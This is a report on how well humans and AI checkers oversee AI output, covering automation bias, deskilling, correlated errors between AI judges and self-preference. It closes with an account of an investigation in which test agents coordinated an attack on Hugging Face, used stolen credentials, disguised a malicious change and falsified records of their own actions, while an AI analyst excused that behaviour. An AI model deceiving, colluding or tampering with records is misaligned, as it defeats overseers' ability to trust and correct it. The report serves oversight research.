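The trial also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. Screening overlooked some of these cancers, so the count is a rough measure of what both the radiologists and the AI missed. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which rules out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit.

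The trial compared two whole systems, so it can't show whether radiologists looked less carefully at scans that the AI rated as low-risk. If they did, the AI's help seems to have more than made up for it. That may be all that matters to a patient, but the trial didn't measure the most important number for judging whether the radiologists would notice if the AI failed.

Screening also has advantages that many kinds of oversight lack. Radiologists are specialists who do the same task thousands of times, and later diagnoses reveal what they and the AI missed. Researchers can therefore test a new tool on old scans before anyone relies on it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* did this for two versions of a screening AI. The older version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, but to only 45.0% of interval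 cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A hospital with such figures can estimate how often a low score is falsely reassuring and decide how much human reading to keep.

### Good advice that people ignore

People also reject correct advice. The dermatologists did so in 61 of the 171 cases where their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model helped doctors diagnose written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results for the trial's 50 doctors. Those with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those using only conventional resources, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

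This counts against the idea that people defer to AI whenever they can. It also shows that independent judgement can make decisions worse, as when a doctor ignores correct advice and reaches a worse diagnosis. A good overseer has to judge which advice to accept, and general warnings to trust AI less could cause overseers to miss errors that the AI has found.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care, though they took longer. Doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

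### What makes people more alert to an AI's errors

A simulator study of professional pilots complicates the earlier evidence that people who feel accountable check more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Only the pilots who said they *felt* accountable did better, and they may have been more careful people to begin with. A rule that makes somebody sign for a decision doesn't necessarily make them feel accountable for it. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing confirming evidence that had not been there, so an overseer's honest account of what they checked may be wrong.

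Adding a second person doesn't reliably help. In another of Skitka's experiments, pairs of students who shared the simulator and its automated aid made about as many errors of both kinds as students who worked alone. The second student also had arithmetic problems to do, which left less attention for the simulator. Even so, the result gives organisations reason to be wary of counting two reviewers who use the same tool as two independent checks.

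The same experiment found that warning students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them catch events that the aid missed. This makes sense because a wary person can check a wrong instruction, but has no hint of where to look when the aid gives no alert. Omission errors may therefore be harder to prevent, and they matter most to an auditor who uses AI to decide which documents to open.

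Expertise protects people to some extent, as it did for the experienced radiologists. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. But experts can easily end up working outside their expertise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi give the example of an experienced programmer who uses an AI agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

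The effort needed to check and correct an AI's output also affects how much people defer to it. People defer more when the output is harder to verify, according to the same medical education review. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports, a task much like a junior auditor's. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured automation, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor.

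In the tumour-cell study, experts abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI estimate about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure. But when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer should reduce anchoring, but the evidence is mixed. The dermatologists gave their own answers first and still abandoned a third of the correct ones that the AI contradicted. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses as either a first or a second opinion. Judging first preserves a record of what the person thought, but it doesn't stop them from changing their mind for a bad reason.

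*AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they also saw visual explanations of the AI's reasoning.

### From short experiments to professional oversight

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours, and in several the researchers chose how often the AI would fail.

| Who did what | How often the AI was wrong | What happened when it was wrong |
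|---|---|---|
| Students in a flight simulator | Wrong instruction on 6% of events | They followed it 65% of the time |
| Radiologists rating mammograms | 30% of suggestions after the first ten | Accuracy was 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced |
| Dermatologists answering questions | 12.5% of answers | They gave up a right answer 35% of the time |
| Pathologists examining lung tissue | 2% of predictions | They adopted the error, with harm, 10% of the time |

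Sterz and colleagues expect people to check a system less as it becomes more reliable, so we might expect the pathologists to have done worst. They did best, but the tasks differ too much for this result to refute the idea. For example, the pathologists may have faced more obvious errors.

Experiments with many planted errors probably overstate how often AI advice misleads professionals, because a tool that was wrong a third of the time wouldn't stay in use for long. The experiments may also understate how readily people accept each error, because participants haven't had months of good advice from the same tool. Professionals have some advantages over participants, such as the chance to ask for more evidence or consult a colleague, and a reputation to protect. But they also have long days of routine work, and their ability to do the work without AI may fade.

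Code reviewers and AI safety researchers seem more at risk of missing errors than the Swedish radiologists. They often don't know their tool's error rate on their current task, and the tool may change every few months. Much of what they check is hard to verify, and some of the faults they miss will never be found. None of the experiments tested people who oversee advanced AI systems for a living, so any estimate of the effect on them is a guess.

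An organisation can learn little from its ordinary records about whether reviewers catch an AI tool's mistakes. If the tool is wrong on 2% of items, 1,000 reviews include only 20 mistakes to catch, and the organisation usually doesn't know which items those are.

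## Whether overseers lose the skills they would need without AI

A reviewer who overlooks an error may have stopped looking closely because the AI usually finds errors first. She may have lost the ability to spot it after years of leaving such work to a tool, or she may never have learned how. The remedy depends on the cause, which a list of missed errors can't show. A warning or a few weeks without the tool might restore her attention. If she has lost the skill, she needs practice, and if she never had it, she needs training from someone who has it.

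### Telling lost skill from lost attention

To show that a skill has decayed, researchers have to test how well experienced people perform without AI, both before they start using it and afterwards. They also need a comparison group that kept working without AI, because performance can change for many other reasons.

Researchers need a different design to test whether newcomers fail to acquire a skill. They can randomly assign learners to practise with or without AI, then test everyone without it on new problems, preferably some weeks later. If inattention is the problem, performance should recover soon after people stop using the tool, before they have had time to relearn a skill.

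In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) proposes a protocol for testing people who check claims with AI, and warns against misreading the results. Comparing people's performance with and without the tool shows how much the tool contributes at that moment, but not that they have lost any skill. Similarly, if a learner who practised with AI scores lower than one who practised without it, she hasn't necessarily got worse.

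Suppose two trainee reviewers each catch 40% of faults at first. After a year, the one who worked with AI catches 50% unaided, and the one who worked without it catches 65%. The trainee who used AI has lost no skill, but she has improved by 10 points instead of 25. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a hint of this pattern in an experiment with logic puzzles. Average scores rose by 1.95 points among people without AI and by 1.32 among people who could use it cheaply, though the difference could be due to chance.

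### Polish doctors before and after AI

The main evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

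Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool was then on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

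| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were comparable, doctors were missing about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found an adenoma. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas less often than before they had it, though that difference could be due to chance.

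Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials of AI in colonoscopy may have made it look more helpful than it was. The trials found that detection was higher with AI than without it, but if the doctors had grown used to AI, their unaided work may have been worse than normal.

### What else could explain the drop

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The later patients included more men, which should have raised detection, but their median age was three years lower, which should have reduced it. Adjusting for sex and age group made almost no difference to the result.

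A change in the mix of patients is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 after. The extra patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the records didn't capture. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

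The drop was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, though the men's change could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had initially been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a few unusually good months are followed by more ordinary ones.

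Even if the AI did cause the drop, lost skill seems an unlikely reason. The doctors did only 18% fewer unaided examinations in the later period, so they still got plenty of practice. It's hard to see how a few months of reduced practice could undo decades of experience. Reduced attention fits better, because a doctor who is used to seeing the AI mark suspicious spots may half wait for the marks when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

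The journal published three replies in December 2025. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) warned against treating the result as a reason to retreat from AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that trainees might learn to look for the AI's markings and never develop the search habits of a good endoscopist. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori answered that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, and that the field now needed trials to find out whether the effect was real.

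### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

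| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the largest fall within the confidence interval is to about 23%, so a lasting drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely. But the AI hadn't improved these doctors' results, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. If they mostly ignored it, removing it would have had little effect on their detection.

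The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian researchers measured unaided work after the AI was removed. If attention lapses while doctors expect help and returns when they don't, that would explain a drop in Poland and none in Norway. Pedersen and colleagues also think the effect may be temporary.

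The Norwegian study is less reassuring about beginners. Their last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and they might have improved more in that time if they had never used AI. The study had no group of beginners who trained without AI to compare them with. Three of the seven beginners also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), compared 4,712 examinations over three years at a Japanese hospital, half in rooms with AI and half in rooms without it. Unaided detection didn't decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates got better. This is evidence against a steady loss of skill, although three more years of experience could have hidden some loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the result, notes that the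 study included no beginners and that some of the researchers had developed the AI system.

### Programmers learning a new library

The evidence that AI stops people from learning a skill is stronger, because researchers can randomise who learns with it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well programmers learned Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. According to Anthropic's account of the research, the 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers. All had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio.

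Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two features with the library. Half could use an AI assistant that would produce the correct code if asked. Both groups then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

The programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who coded by hand averaged 67%. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes instead of 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code is wrong. Programmers without AI ran into more errors while they worked, and the researchers think fixing these errors taught them how to debug.

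How people used the AI made a large difference. The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
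| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people who used AI to understand the code averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked by hand. The other twelve averaged about 33%. Leaving everything to the AI saved about five minutes. Of the six methods, relying on the AI to check the code is the closest to AI-assisted review. It was also the slowest and had the lowest scores.

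These groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the AI. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of coding agents, partly addresses this problem by accounting for participants' background ability. People who accepted the agent's changes automatically still tended to understand the code less well than people who reviewed each file's changes.

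Shen and Tamkin's experiment is good evidence that people learn less about unfamiliar code when they use AI to produce it quickly. It doesn't show that anyone lost a skill they already had. The quiz also came straight after the task, so a programmer who used AI might catch up over months of working with the library.

### Less effort after using AI

Some experiments suggest that people who have just used AI also try less hard without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants worked through twelve fraction problems with or without AI, then did more without it. Those who had used AI solved fewer of the later problems and skipped more. They are unlikely to have forgotten fractions within twelve problems, so they more likely lost persistence than skill. This experiment may have exaggerated the effect, because people who couldn't do fractions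 could pass the entry test by copying the AI's answers. The researchers ran a second experiment to address this.

People may also fail to notice how much they depend on the tool. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with AI help averaged 27 of the 64 discs at the end of a game, against 22 for players without it. The players who had been helped had no reliable advantage in later rounds without AI, yet still rated their own success more highly. Players who did best with the AI tended to do worse without it. A manager who picked overseers by their results with AI might therefore pick the wrong people.

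Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity while people wrote essays. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi report that those who used a language model had weaker brain connectivity. Bodkin and colleagues add that these writers remembered less of their work and felt less ownership of it. We would expect a brain to do less when a tool does part of the job, so these findings don't show that the writers lost any ability.

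### Pilots, auditors and the supply of new overseers

Of the professions studied, airline pilots may be the most like overseers of AI, because they watch an automated system and take over when it fails. Trattner cites a 2014 study in which Casner and colleagues found that pilots' flying skills deteriorate when they rarely practise them. Thinking skills, such as navigating and recalling procedures, deteriorated most. That is worrying for auditors and reviewers, whose work is almost entirely thinking.

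None of the studies described here followed trainee auditors, junior code reviewers or content moderators, so any claim about them is extrapolated from doctors, programmers and pilots. The reports from AI researchers that they have lost track of their own code are also inconclusive, because the researchers may have lost the skill to follow it or may have stopped reading it.

Still, the evidence gives more reason to worry about newcomers than about veterans. Suppose a firm has 100 reviewers who each catch 70% of faults unaided. Ten retire each year, and their replacements, who trained with AI, catch 40% unaided. After five years the average is 55%. After ten it is 40%, and the veterans who could have taught the newcomers are gone. No individual has lost any skill, so a before-and-after study of the veterans would show no decline. The firm's ordinary records might not show the drop in the average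 either, because the newcomers' assisted results could be as good as anyone's.

### Which skills overseers still need

People who are less worried about deskilling reply that some skills are no longer worth keeping. An overseer with good tools can use the time saved to direct them, choose which outputs to sample and test how often the tools fail.

Van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation". An endoscopist whose AI reliably spots polyps might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this shift is safe as long as institutions preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing, degraded or misleading.

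The colonoscopy studies don't settle whether doctors use the freed attention well. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, which would fit doctors shifting their attention to serious growths, but the numbers were small. In the Japanese data, doctors without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as doctors with AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about those data, suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. However, the study didn't randomise patients, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't match.

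Programming gives the reply some support. Anthropic accepts that remembering the syntax of functions will matter less as AI writes more code, so its researchers focused the quiz on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which they considered most important for overseeing AI. But participants with AI failed to learn those skills. If the same thing happens at work, programmers will lose skills they still need to oversee AI, as well as obsolete ones.

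The reply fails when overseers have to work without the tool or judge whether to trust it. Skill at directing the tool is no use during an outage or after an attacker has tampered with it. Judging whether to trust the tool is a more common problem, and here the new skills often depend on the old ones.

Checking a sample of an AI tool's work helps only if the people checking it can recognise errors. Suppose an audit firm wants to know how many errors its tool misses, so it asks staff to recheck by hand 1,000 invoices that the tool has passed, which contain 20 errors. Staff who can catch 70% of errors will find 14, and staff who can catch only 20% will find four. If they find only four, the firm will think its tool misses less than a third as many errors as the better auditors would have found.

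An organisation can test an AI tool without staff who can do the task unaided if the correct answers become known later by other means, as in breast screening. In much of auditing and AI safety research they don't, so somebody has to be able to do the original task well. Not every overseer needs this skill, but a firm that relies on a few experts for it has to keep training their successors.

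## Whether an AI assistant misses what the AI it checks gets wrong

An audit firm whose staff can no longer recheck invoices by hand might use a second AI tool to do it. This helps only if the second tool catches errors the first one missed. If the tools were trained on similar data, they may pass the same bad invoices, and the firm would take their agreement as evidence that the invoices were correct.

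### What shared errors cost

Correlated errors are mistakes that two checkers make on the same items more often than chance would predict. Suppose one checker misses a share *p* of faults, another misses a share *q*, and their misses have correlation *r*. The share of faults that both miss is

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

This formula extends the one from Ghanem and Al-Bander to checkers of unequal skill. If each checker misses 20% of faults and *r* is zero, 4% of faults get past both. If *r* is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.16, or 8 percentage points, and 12% get past both. The second checker catches only 8 of every 20 faults that the first misses, instead of the 16 it would catch if *r* were zero.

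A person who defers to an AI assistant adds a second kind of correlation between her errors and the assistant's. Suppose a reviewer working alone would miss 20% of faults, and her assistant independently misses 20%. If, half the time, she relies on the assistant and doesn't check for herself when it flags nothing, together they miss 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12% of faults. This is the same result as before, even though the assistant's misses are independent of those she would make alone.

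The two kinds of correlation compound. Suppose an AI author overlooks 20 faults, and an assistant with *r* = 0.5 overlooks 12 of them. A reviewer who looked for herself would miss about 2.4 of those 12. If she trusts the assistant half the time and looks for herself the other half, she would miss about 7.2. If all three had missed faults independently, only about 0.8 of the 20 would have got through.

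### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Researchers can estimate *r* by giving many models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing wrong answers at random would have matched a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. On the other leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

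Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where they had the data, for size and design.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so the researchers subtracted this chance agreement. They also counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

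Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. Two newer studies are closer to oversight because they tested models as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent judges:

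*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of judges. For nine judges with *r* = 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli's corresponding estimate for human annotators was 5.8.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, so an overseer who treated their agreement as near-certainty would be wrong about one time in eleven.

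*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models. Each judge saw two responses to the same prompt and had to pick the one the dataset marked as better. The table compares three groups of judges on the same 400 pairs. Open-weight models are ones anyone can download and run.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
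|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last three models come from three different companies, yet they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Among the study's six leading models, pairs from different companies were about as correlated as pairs of Gemini models. The average correlation between leading and small models was much lower, at 0.07.

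Using a different type of AI judge, such as a "decision model", may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared decision models with language models at scoring work against written criteria. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study tested only two decision models, too few to say much about the type.

### Shared mistakes or a faulty answer key?

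Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong about an item, every judge that answers it correctly will seem to make the same error. This matters most for accurate judges, because they make few real errors.

Suppose that roughly 3% of the answer key is wrong and that two judges otherwise err independently. If each judge is marked wrong 8% of the time, like the best group in the table, the faulty key alone would produce a correlation of about 0.32. If each is marked wrong 34% of the time, like the small models, the correlation would be only about 0.02. A faulty key could therefore make capable models look more alike even if they weren't.

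Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the key at random hardly changed their main estimate, but that estimate was for the small models, where the calculation predicts little effect. To check whether some items were hard for all models, they also adjusted for how often the small models got each item wrong. This left the correlation between leading models on these pairs almost unchanged.

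The answer key would have to be wrong on about 5% of items to explain the whole correlation of 0.56, which seems high but not impossible. On a second dataset, where the task was to judge which response was safer, the same three leading models agreed with the key only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. The models may have shared a standard that differed from the human annotators'. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists unstated conventions and disagreement between human raters among the possible causes of shared errors, but its data can't distinguish between them.

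A second AI model won't flag a departure from a human standard if it departs in the same direction, which is a problem either way for an overseer who wants that standard applied. Correlation that comes from matters of taste is less of a concern when the overseer is looking for bugs or false entries. None of these studies measured whether AI reviewers miss the same bugs.

A single correlation figure can also make judges look more independent than they are. In one test, Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that judges with the same bias would be wrong together. The average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, but the judges' majority verdicts became less reliable.

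### Self-preference

Self-preference is an AI model's tendency to rate its own output, or that of similar models, above equally good work by others. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, a large Llama model scored 51% and a small Qwen model 41%. But a large Qwen model judging their written answers marked the small Qwen model right 71% of the time and the Llama model 67%.

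The bias extended beyond models from the judge's own developer. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. This is a correlation, and the researchers note that proving causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

Much of this bias may arise without favouritism. Kim, Garg and colleagues describe a simpler mechanism, in which a judge that would give a wrong answer itself marks that answer as right when another model gives it. In their data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, since a judge can't give credit for a correct answer that conflicts with its own.

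Whatever causes this bias, an AI assistant that has it could do more harm than one that only misses errors. If a human auditor corrected an AI-written report and asked the assistant which version to keep, it might recommend the one with the mistakes.

### AI reviewers of research papers

Peer review is one example of such agreement. For *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI models review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. Scores from different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. AI reviews of the same paper were also more alike in content than human reviews. One model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of more than a fifth of the papers.

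The researchers then had a model rewrite each paper without adding any experiments. This cost about 25 cents a paper and raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The rewriting models all came from OpenAI, and OpenAI's reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Anthropic's Claude did, which fits self-preference. Some of the increase may have been deserved if the rewriting made papers clearer, but the researchers found that the more substantial changes were mostly invented interpretations the results didn't support.

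Baumann and colleagues accept that human reviewers are inconsistent, citing an experiment at another conference in which about half the accepted papers would have been rejected by different reviewers. But they argue that human errors are scattered and partly cancel out when a committee combines several reviews, whereas AI reviewers tend to err in the same direction. An author who works out how to please one human reviewer also learns little about how to please the next, while a rewrite that works on one AI reviewer often works on the others.

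This argument is sound, but the score correlations don't prove that AI reviewers make the same errors. Two good reviewers will also agree, and there are no known correct scores to check them against. The researchers offer some further evidence from 8,015 real submissions that had both human reviews and reviews that a detector classed as AI-written. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. But people made the final decisions, so human scores might predict those decisions better even if they were no better at identifying good papers.

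### The Hugging Face investigation

In the summer of 2026, three investigators had to rely on an AI model that had taken part in the events they were investigating. In July, OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended them to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, to find out what the agents had done and why. It also contracted Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who did most of the transcript analysis.

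The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. It left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI removed confidential material from the report. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of model use for the analysis.

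METR's investigators say they knew that a damaging report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for answering questions and supplying more data on request.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators couldn't query it because OpenAI had blocked access to it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that the investigators also used for nearly all of their analysis.

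The investigators had six days on site, spread over three visits, and couldn't have read all the evidence themselves. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the average transcript had two million tokens and a person could read 20,000 an hour, reading all the transcripts would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work.

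### How the AI analysts worked

The investigators directed GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often directed further agents. They ran twelve searches through all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions.

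These analysts produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators had no time to read much of what three of the twelve searches produced in the final round. They read many of the agents' messages themselves, but saw the transcripts mostly in excerpts that an analyst had selected. They also read some excerpts chosen at random and some that OpenAI's researchers had pointed to.

The investigators checked some of the results against outside evidence. For example, the transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so the analysts built a method to estimate the times. The investigators asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found the estimates accurate to within a few minutes. In a larger test against known times, the method's median error was about 12 seconds, though its largest error was about nine hours.

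Another check changed the course of the investigation. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. To see how much was missing, they had an analyst look for the agent that wrote each of 100 randomly sampled messages. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analyst identified the agent for only three of those. OpenAI later repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. With the larger set, an analyst traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to an agent.

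AI help suited this task because finding the origin of a message among more than a thousand long transcripts is slow, but a person can quickly confirm the match once an analyst has found it. Most of the investigators' questions were harder to check. They needed a lot of surrounding context to check a claim about why an agent had acted as it did, and they often had to trust the analyst's answer.

### What the AI analysts got wrong

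METR describes several mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked for anything interesting in the transcripts, many of the resulting claims proved unfounded on inspection.

The analysts' first search for deception also missed that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. A later search aimed at such tampering found it in at least 96 transcripts but still missed several cases, including one by the agent that had set up the main message board. The results depended on how the investigators worded the question. One search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their records, while earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around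 50%.

The most revealing mistake was one of tone. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst that wrote this up didn't make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change and the agent that submitted it might have believed that the project's owner had too.

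The two checks were correlated, as the second analyst shared the first one's leniency instead of correcting it. If the investigators had relied on the analysts' agreement, they would have become more confident in a misleading account. They noticed the problem because they knew enough about the incident to judge the behaviour themselves.

METR says GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. That might be self-preference, since it and the agent probably got many of their values and habits from similar training. It might also be a general weakness of language models, which could take on the viewpoint of any long document they read. The investigators had no model from another developer to compare it with, so it's unclear which explanation is right in this case.

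METR lists only the mistakes that somebody caught, and the investigators expect there were others. They think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

### Was the method good enough?

In a post about the investigation, Greenblatt said he found that the analysts' work often left out key details, was overconfident, or was very hard to understand. Being about as capable as the agents they were studying wasn't enough for the analysts to explain what those agents had done. A single analyst could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, and analysts may have struggled to get useful work from the agents working under them.

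The investigators made up for this by checking the most important claims by hand and by asking analysts to set out their evidence so that a person could follow it. Even so, they learned some of the central facts only on their third visit, including the falsified records, one agent's role in coordinating hundreds of others, and the overall organisation of the agents' projects. In several cases, they reached a decent understanding only on the last day of that visit. More data explains part of this, but they might have found more on a fourth visit.

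METR saw no specific lie in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. The model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and the investigators worried that reading about such cooperation might encourage more of it.

They still thought the method was worth using. METR says a comparable investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. Greenblatt adds that future incidents may be harder to investigate. In this one, the agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language and weren't generally much more capable than people, and the investigators had no strong reason to think that the analysts would deliberately sabotage their work.

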